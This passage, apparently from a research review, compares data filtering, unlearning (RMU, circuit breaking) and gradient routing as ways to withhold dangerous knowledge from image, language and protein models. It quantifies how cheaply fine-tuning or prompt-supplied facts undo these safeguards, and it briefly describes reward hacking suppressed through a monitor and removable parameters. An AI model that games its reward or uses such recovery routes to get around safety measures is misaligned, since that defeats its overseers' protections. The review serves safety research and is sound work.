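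The models in these experiments were small and old-fashioned by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at larger scale, because a detector of the same accuracy leaves more child pictures in a larger dataset. Their results fit this, since the model trained on LAION-Face, the larger dataset, needed fewer attempts than the one trained on CC3M. But the filter missed twice as large a share of the child pictures in LAION-Face as in CC3M, which could also explain the difference.

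The age of the architecture probably has an effect in the same direction. The experiments used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, and in Zhang and colleagues' audit of unsafe pairs, newer models were much better at drawing two requested items together. A modern model might therefore need fewer examples of children, or combine children with other things more readily. Nobody has published a matching pair of large modern models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, that would settle this.

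The proxy could overstate or understate how well a model trained on filtered data can produce the excluded content. Glasses are small and common, and the filtered data still contained many adults wearing them, so adding them to a face is easy. The real case involves whole bodies and poses, and a small model might fail at it for reasons unrelated to filtering. But glasses also cover part of the face and can make a child harder to recognize, which would lower the raters' confidence. Offenders may also want particular features that the raters weren't asked about, and they may be willing to make far more than 12 attempts.

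The experiments also tested filtering alone, but a closed service usually has other safeguards, and their benefits can multiply with those of filtering. Suppose an attempt succeeds 70% of the time without filtering and 23% of the time with it, and a separate check on the output catches 99% of the successes in both cases. With filtering, a user would need about 1,300 attempts instead of 430 for a 95% chance of getting one successful picture past the check. Filtering would therefore give the provider three times as many chances to notice the account, although, as Creţu and colleagues point out, a determined offender can spread the attempts over several accounts.

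## Language and protein models trained on filtered data

Filtering training data has worked much better for language models than it did for keeping pictures of children out of image models, at least when the excluded content is a scientific subject. The best evidence comes from researchers who trained models on data with and without the subject and compared filtering with methods that suppress the knowledge after training.

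### Scrambling what a model already knows

The usual unlearning method in these comparisons is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The paper also introduced the usual test, WMDP, which stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". In the paper's published version, the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. A public test of dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbors and components. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

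RMU fine-tunes a finished model on a mixture of excluded and harmless text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* writes its two aims as

excluded text: make ‖*h*′ − *k* · *u*‖² small

harmless text: make ‖*h*′ − *h*‖² small

Here *h* and *h*′ are the activations of the original and edited models at one layer, *u* is a random direction chosen before training, and *k* is a large number. For any question about viruses, the edited model's later layers receive much the same meaningless signal, so the model answers badly. The two terms don't require the network to lose its facts about viruses, which fits the article's conclusion that the unlearning is mostly shallow.

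Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, consider a random target unnecessary, and found that *k* takes a lot of tuning. Their method, circuit breaking, turns the activations on harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones. It minimizes

max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′))

The cosine is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the maximum stops training from turning them past perpendicular. As before, another term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with nearly all the weight on turning the harmful activations and ends with the weight split equally between the two terms.

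On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model, circuit breaking cut the rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. But none of the attacks altered the model's parameters, which anyone who downloads the model can do.

### A model that never learned the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never learned about biological threats would be harder to retrain than one whose knowledge a developer had suppressed. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

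Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidates from 15,231 papers on threat-related biology, and the researchers kept a term only if such papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. A program then searches the training data for these terms and keeps every document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the documents. A small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain threat-related knowledge. The pipeline added at most 0.83% to the compute used for training, because the word search takes very little compute and the classifier processes only about 8% of the documents.

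Almost all the labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in other forms. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too.

In one test, the word list alone caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strong filter deletes everything the list flags without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific and instructional text.

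The result was hard to measure because a model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 32% of the questions, three language models all chose the correct answer after seeing only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

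| Filter in main stage / final stage | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list / word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list / list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier / list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

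With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as chance. With the options shown, they still scored about ten points above chance, so filtering removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Those ten points could come from hints in the wording or from general knowledge of biology that rules out some answers.

The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The score on MMLU, a broad test that includes some biology, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter, but that may be chance. Another filtered model gained seven points on a reading test, and a biology filter should not cause such a gain.

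### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted learning this material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models protected by circuit breaking or by a version of it with adversarial training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, much as pictures of other celebrities brought back erased ones in image models. The filtered models' scores on threat-related questions didn't rise after the same fine-tuning, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to bring back.

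The post-training methods are a weak comparison, though. The 300 million tokens of retraining are less than 0.06% of what the models originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such retraining run costs about $50, while all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000. Creţu and colleagues' standard is the effort of training from scratch, and the filter falls short of it by a factor of about 1,800 in tokens.

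O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining can easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, citing the cost of making WMDP, which was over $200,000. That figure supports their point less than it seems to, because Li and colleagues give it as the cost of writing the questions, while the papers used for retraining came from PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to collect, but nobody has measured how much that would slow an attacker.

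The team also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than just leaving them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, some subtle and some absurd, and mixed the results into the final training stage. It didn't help much. The models were slightly slower to relearn the material by one measure, but the false papers often raised their scores on threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

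### Putting the facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

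Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes threat-related text even when that text is in the prompt. The two methods cover different weaknesses. But no defense the researchers tested, alone or combined, worked when they retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

This result confirms the argument in *UnUnlearning* for facts that fit in a paragraph. But finding an answer in an abstract is mostly a reading task, so the test doesn't show that a filtered model could work with a whole field absent from its training data. The researchers also note that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model.

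That reply is weaker for a model that searches the web by itself, since the model may find passages its user wouldn't have found. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses for open models, but notes that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool retrieves. The provider of a closed model could make use of this weakness by connecting the filtered model to a restricted database for vetted researchers only.

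### Removing words instead of documents

A web page about growing vegetables without soil may mention *E. coli* once. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page, so it either lets some medicine through or discards a lot of text about farming. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, in their experiments on removing medicine while keeping biology. The training loss becomes

Σ *m*ᵢ · (−log *p*ᵢ)

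where −log *p*ᵢ is the usual penalty for the *i*th token, and *m*ᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the version called masking, the network still reads the medical tokens as context. In token removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the network never reads them. Removal keeps out more of the subject but leaves gaps in the sentences.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features of an existing language model that respond to medicine, and labeled tokens as medical if they strongly activated several of these features. They then used the labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus", for example, may mean influenza or a computer virus. Its output still differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens.

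Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had removed 3% to 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced the models' ability in medicine equally, token filtering reduced their ability in biology less. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. It slightly lowered the biology score and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

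These models answered ordinary health questions with fluent nonsense, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Another language model rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but its ratings differed little on everyday, non-medical questions.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. The largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute after token removal, and about 1/30 after document filtering. The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones did.

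The 7,000 figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it measures how well a model predicts medical words, which the filter keeps it from being trained to do. The exam scores are a fairer test, and they show a much smaller difference between the two kinds of filter.

### How filtering compares with RMU

Rathi and Radford also compared how much retraining on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

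Before retraining, the RMU model was by far the worst at predicting medical text, so a developer who tested the models only at that stage would have called it the safest. During retraining, it recovered almost at once, while the filtered models relearned gradually. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the same rapid recovery when RMU is applied in addition to filtering.

The gap between RMU and filtering also widened with scale. The retraining needed, as a share of original training, fell with model size for every kind of model, but it fell fastest for RMU. If the trend continues, unlearning methods like RMU will fall further behind filtering as models grow.

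Document filtering did much worse relative to unlearning in Rathi and Radford's study than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it lasted over ten times longer than circuit breaking. The studies differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and the score that counted as recovery, so the cause is unclear. One likely reason is that *Deep Ignorance* filtered more thoroughly. Its word list missed almost nothing but raised many false alarms, whereas Rathi and Radford set their document classifier to balance the two kinds of error.

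When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if set to remove anything remotely suspicious, but that made the model worse at everything else, and only larger models recovered much of the loss. The researchers also warn that the trend with size might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

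Another worry about filtering is that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject it doesn't recognize. To test this, the researchers trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

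Their explanation is that refusal only requires the model to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This also limits later refusal training, because the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both subjects were missing from their training data. A developer who wants a model to allow one subject and refuse the other therefore needs a filter that keeps the first and removes the second.

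### Viral proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. They help biologists predict what a mutation will do, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models' parameters, and some leave viral data out of the training set. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this filtering works by training models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, an existing model family.

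The boundary was easier to draw for proteins than for text, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. In one task, the researchers compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in those trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

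Filtering affected virus families very unevenly, which the average does not show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins. They were also the only family in which the researchers could confirm a loss on the mutation task. A filter can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses.

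This also explains why the narrowest filter did surprisingly well. In models with 650 million parameters, it had nearly two thirds of the broadest filter's effect while removing about a fortieth as many entries. When a filter covered only some viral families, the models stayed about as good at the others. A developer who wants to separate closely related content needs that precision, but it also means that the filter gives no protection against a dangerous family missing from its list.

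Maiwald and colleagues undid the filter by retraining the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. The required data was less than half a percent of the original training set.

Larger models take more compute to restore. Recovering the ability to predict hidden amino acids took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Larger models learned more from each step of retraining, but they had further to improve. Between the two largest sizes, the compute needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, though the increase between the smaller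 sizes was much steeper.

The larger protein models also needed a larger *share* of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

Training without viral data restored some, but not all, of the ability that filtering had removed. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained 0.091 ahead.

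The $80 excludes the cost of finding the sequences, but most of them are already public, so an attacker might have an easier time here than with a language model, where collecting the right text could be the hard part. The study trained each model only once and used a single design, so small differences between sizes may be chance.

### Why knowledge is easier to withhold than behavior

Filtering has been much less useful against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It resisted retraining only slightly better than its counterpart trained on unfiltered data, and it was much easier to manipulate with a few examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

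O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it from a few documents. Insulting someone requires a certain style but no special information, and ordinary text contains all the words for it. Other researchers had found that models sometimes need to see bad behavior to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities but not of facts, though they base this on a few small models.

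The same reasoning explains why combinations are hard to exclude, since a model that knows both parts needs no further information. A missing fact is different, because the model has to guess it. If a task requires ten facts that a model lacks, and it has a one in four chance of guessing each, it gets all ten right about once in a million attempts. (This assumes that the facts are unrelated and that the user can't look any of them up.)

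Image models show the same difference. After filtering, prompts never produced the unfamiliar character Sprigatito, but they did produce a child with glasses. How well filtering works seems to depend more on whether the model can infer the missing content from the remaining data than on the kind of model.

By this reasoning, filtering should work best on large bodies of specialized fact. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found roughly this when they reviewed the research in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They conclude that filtering out entire scientific fields can give lasting protection, but that filtering out narrower topics does not. A developer who wants to remove only the small part of biology relevant to weapons may therefore have to remove much of the permitted biology around it to get lasting protection.

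Some subjects may be impossible to split into content to allow and content to exclude. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive computer security as an open problem, since a person who fixes a software flaw needs to know much of what an attacker knows. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, though it is hard to learn much from one failure when developers publish so little about their filters.

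The successes also depend on proxy tests. Medical exams and viral protein scores don't measure anyone's ability to cause harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, the word list came from the same collection of papers that experts had used to write WMDP questions, so the filter targeted roughly the material on the test. Its score is good evidence that a developer can remove a subject after collecting thousands of examples of it, but it is little evidence that filtering removes dangerous knowledge nobody thought to include in the collection.

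## Separating or suppressing the unwanted part during training

A data filter misses some of the documents it should catch, and it also removes whatever else the model could have learned from the documents it deletes. Several newer methods instead train on the excluded class but control its effect on the model. Some confine what the model learns from that class to parameters that the developer later deletes. Others train the model to get worse at the excluded subject, or train a new network to imitate a model in which that subject has been suppressed.

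### Parameters set aside for deletion

Normally, every training example can change every parameter. The training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) sets parts of the gradient to zero for chosen examples, so that examples of the unwanted content mainly change one region of the network. The developer deletes that region after training.

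The researchers tested gradient routing on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They aimed to exclude stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the collection. When they labeled all of these stories, ordinary filtering made the excluded ability hardest to restore through retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, especially as more data was routed.

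Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the labeled stories have built up features for forests in the chosen region, those features also help predict the unlabeled forest stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the network's activations. Afterward, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that number, although nobody had routed them. This effect helps catch dangerous documents that nobody labeled, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to exclude California and keep Oregon.

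Their test on a larger model, with 700 million parameters, gave less clear results. They routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on threat-related biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two threat-related documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. So the removal ended up concentrated on biology, but retraining on two documents is a very mild test.

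*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) describes a less damaging version called selective gradient masking. Labeled examples of the excluded class update only the dedicated parameters. Labeled examples of the permitted class run with the dedicated parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled examples update all parameters as usual.

The researchers measured how much the unlabeled examples taught the rest of the network by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked through, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all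 of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Because two languages are much easier to separate than two sciences, Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, aiming to exclude biology but keep the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which deleted the neighboring subjects too. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighboring subjects, the model was better than the strictly filtered one but worse than the weakly filtered one. The method also needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

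Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles activations. The original training set held about 137 million tokens of biology, so the retraining needed about two thirds as much. That is close to teaching the subject from scratch, but the result comes from a very small model. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply missing facts in the prompt, as with filtering.

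### Modules that a provider can switch on

If a developer can delete the dedicated parameters, a provider can also keep them and decide who gets to use them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

*h*′ = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂ *E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ *E*ₙ(*h*)

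where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core module, which is always active, and each *m* is 1 if the provider switches that subject's module on and 0 if not. A vetted laboratory could use the model with its virology module, and everyone else could use it without.

Researchers used a method called GRAM to train models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. With complete labels, one training run gave about the same results as training five separate models on differently filtered data. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of data filtering for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a much larger scale than earlier tests of gradient routing.

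GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of training an ordinary model would need to predict a subject's text equally well. On excluded subjects, the filtered model scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM's lower score is a clear improvement, but a model that predicts a subject's text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training has hardly lost the subject. Much of the score may reflect general skill with language, which no method should remove. The retraining tests were also limited to about half a million tokens per subject.

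A simpler design did nearly as well when the labels were complete. The researchers trained a core model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each sensitive subject. But the add-ons interfered with each other when several were active at once, and missing labels hurt this design as much as filtering. Anthropic, the AI company that employs two of GRAM's authors, says it has not applied the method to any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of the most capable ones.

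Gradient routing may also help with unwanted behavior, where filtering has been less useful. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the score it is trained to maximize. A monitor flagged suspicious attempts, which updated only a removable set of parameters. Because the monitor made systematic errors, filtering out or penalizing the flagged attempts failed to prevent reward hacking. Deleting the removable parameters reduced or stopped it, and the model kept its improvement on the intended tasks. The experiments used models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

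### Splitting each caption between branches

*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model designed to keep what it learns about sand, shadows and camera angles from a photograph of a rifle on a beach, but not what it learns about the rifle. The model, developed at Adobe and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has three sets of attention layers, called the shared, safe and unsafe branches, each with its own parameters.

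Before training, a language model splits every caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. A picture of a permitted subject uses the safe branch instead of the unsafe one. At each layer, the program adds the results of the two active branches to the unfinished picture *x*:

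*x* ← *x* + Δ*x*(shared) + Δ*x*(safe or unsafe)

After training, the developer detaches the unsafe branch. No other branch received the word "rifle" in training, so the model should no longer be able to connect the word with pictures of rifles. The rest of the network still works because it trained on permitted subjects without the unsafe branch.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the idea. The digits 0 to 4 are permitted and 5 to 9 are excluded. Thick strokes appear in the training data only on excluded digits. With the unsafe branch removed, the model draws thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in the training data, and doesn't draw 5 to 9. The shared branch learned thickness from the excluded digits and combined it with the permitted ones.

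This is compositional generalization, which also makes forbidden pairs hard to exclude. If the excluded class were "a thick 3" instead of the digits 5 to 9, this model would produce it. Pristine Models are designed to make such transfers easier, so they are well suited to excluding a whole subject but poorly suited to excluding a pair of permitted parts.

For a larger test, the researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. They permitted 131 classes, mostly dogs and their wild relatives, and excluded the other 869. In a harder version, they permitted 150 classes chosen at random, which included golden retrievers but not Labradors. They also trained on CC12M, a set of about 12 million web pictures, and excluded 11 categories, including firearms, fictional characters, children and some harmless subjects such as jeans. The table gives the results for the newer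 of the two architectures they tried.

| Training | Dogs permitted: permitted / excluded classes drawn | Random classes permitted: permitted / excluded classes drawn | CC12M: excluded content drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 83% / 56% | 57% / 53% | 56.4% |
| Permitted data only | 79% / 0% | 25% / 1% | 5.9% |
| Pristine Model | 91% / 0% | 39% / 1% | 13.3% |

On dogs, the Pristine Model excluded as much as filtering did and drew the permitted classes better. It also drew them better than the model trained on everything, but that lead may not mean much, since all three models drew between 80% and 82% of permitted classes correctly on the older architecture. On that architecture, the concept-erasure method UCE, applied to the model trained on all the data, left 7% of excluded classes recognizable and drew 79% of permitted ones correctly. The Pristine Model left 0% recognizable and drew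 81% correctly.

The zero rate holds only for prompts that name the excluded class. When prompts described the class instead, such as "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybug, the newer model drew it 6.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the model trained on everything. At a 6.2% rate, someone who makes 47 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one image of the excluded class.

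The random split is closer to the problem of excluding content that closely resembles what is permitted, and on that split the model lost much of its ability to generate permitted content. It still did better than the filtered model, which had too few pictures to learn from. On CC12M, the Pristine Model followed permitted prompts better than the filtered model but produced excluded content more than twice as often. A user would need about 22 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting excluded content at least once, compared with 50 for the filtered model.

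Sundara Rajan and colleagues do not report trying to restore the excluded classes by further training. This gap is important because the shared branch and the layers outside the branches all learned from the excluded pictures. They may still be able to draw a rifle under the name "object", and a little fine-tuning might reconnect that ability to the word "rifle". Selective gradient masking guards against this by preventing labelled examples of excluded content from updating the shared parts of the model.

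They also did not test forbidden combinations of parts that are each permitted. They did show that the wording of the split affects what transfers. When they sent a material such as bronze to the shared branch, the model could apply it to dogs, although the training images showed the material mostly on excluded objects. When they sent the material to the unsafe branch along with the object, the model produced worse bronze dogs. A developer could make a forbidden pair less likely by sending one of its parts to the unsafe branch, but this would also weaken that part in every other picture.

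*Beyond Memorization* tries to make the separation within a single training picture. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning an image model on a picture of Po, the hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*, so that it learns the general idea of a panda doing kung fu but not the copyrighted character. Let *g* be the gradient for the general caption and *s* the gradient for the protected features. The program removes the part of *g* that points along *s*:

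*g*′ = *g* − [(*g* · *s*) / (*s* · *s*)] · *s*

The method then rescales *g*′ to the original length and uses it for the update. A very small step in this direction leaves the error on the protected features unchanged. Real steps are larger and can change that error slightly, and these changes could add up over thousands of steps. The method also can't remove what the model knew about Po before fine-tuning began.

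### Training against the excluded subject

In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi use the documents that a filter would throw away as negative examples. They ranked web documents by medical content, removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and trained language models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step on the most medical documents, in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

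ordinary text: θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(θ)

medical text: θ ← θ + *c* · η · ∇ℓ(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient, η is the step size, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Raising the loss on a finished model often damages its other abilities. Here, the ordinary steps in between keep rebuilding them.

Training programs keep a running average of past gradients to smooth their steps, and DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. When the smallest model used a single average for both, its loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and its loss on medical text rose by 11.0 instead of 0.47. The higher medical loss did not make the model harder to retrain, so a developer who looked only at that loss would have picked the worse version.

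The table compares four methods at about 1 billion parameters. A higher loss means the model gives less probability to correct exam answers, relative to a model trained on all the data. RMU and DETER were applied in addition to document filtering. The last column shows the amount of medical text needed for each model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Medical rise ÷ biology rise | Retraining tokens |
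|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 2.9 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 3.0 | 0.23 million |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 4.2 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 6.9 | 2.09 million |

DETER damaged the model's knowledge of biology about half as much as token filtering or RMU did, and only a little more than document filtering. RMU appeared to suppress the unwanted knowledge slightly better before retraining, but again this advantage didn't last. DETER also worked better in larger models. At 113 million parameters, it damaged biology slightly more than RMU did, and restoring the unwanted knowledge took only three times as much retraining as it did after document filtering, compared with 20 times in the larger model.

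But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the text used to train the model. Creţu and colleagues' standard for open models is training from scratch, and DETER falls short of it by a factor of about 10,000. Filtering alone falls short by a factor of about 200,000.

A model's ability to predict medical papers is also easier to restore than its ability to answer medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining until it reached 0.08% of the original training, the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model trained with document filtering. By then, token filtering had matched DETER, so the 20-fold gap probably overstates DETER's lasting advantage over token filtering, the better kind of filter.

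The method also depends on a good classifier. If the classifier mistakes a biology article for medicine, an ordinary filter removes the article from the training data, but DETER may train the model against it. Starting the suppression later in training made a model with 521 million parameters harder to retrain, but also raised its loss on biology from 0.70 to 1.02. The researchers trained each model from only one random starting point, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

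### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also produce a student that lacks an ability suppressed in the teacher.

Researchers started with a language model trained on English and Korean, and a clean one trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to match the clean model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the clean one. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to match the same outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the clean model.

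This is unusually direct evidence that testing a model's outputs can't show whether an ability is gone. Unlike most recovery tests on image models, the study includes a model that never had the ability. The researchers found the same pattern with addition and subtraction as the permitted class and multiplication and division as the excluded class. These two classes are much more closely related than English and Korean.

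A developer usually has no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppress the excluded ability with an ordinary unlearning method and use the resulting model as the teacher. When the excluded ability is Korean, the teacher's predictions on Korean text are uninformative, and a new student model can learn little from them. The student still learns English because the teacher's predictions on English text remain useful.

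Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. The starting point for the repair is

θ(start) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · *N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α makes the excluded ability harder to restore but takes more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

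The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO made threat-related biology and computer security harder to relearn, but it lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They may be right, but they didn't test this by training on more text.

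The student can also inherit the teacher's errors in separating permitted from excluded content. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher produced by RMU solved only 62% of the permitted problems and still solved 6.8% of the excluded ones. A teacher produced by another unlearning method solved 80% of the permitted problems and 1.3% of the excluded ones. The student copied from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to retraining. Distillation can make a separation last longer, but its accuracy still depends on the unlearning step.

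### Naming the excluded class in advance

Gradient routing, Pristine Models and DETER all require the developer to name the excluded class and label at least some examples of it before main training starts. Distillation lets the developer decide later, but still before training the student. If a law changes or someone discovers a new danger afterward, the developer has to repeat an expensive training run or fall back on post-hoc suppression. Sundara Rajan and colleagues accept this limitation and present their method as a complement to concept erasure.

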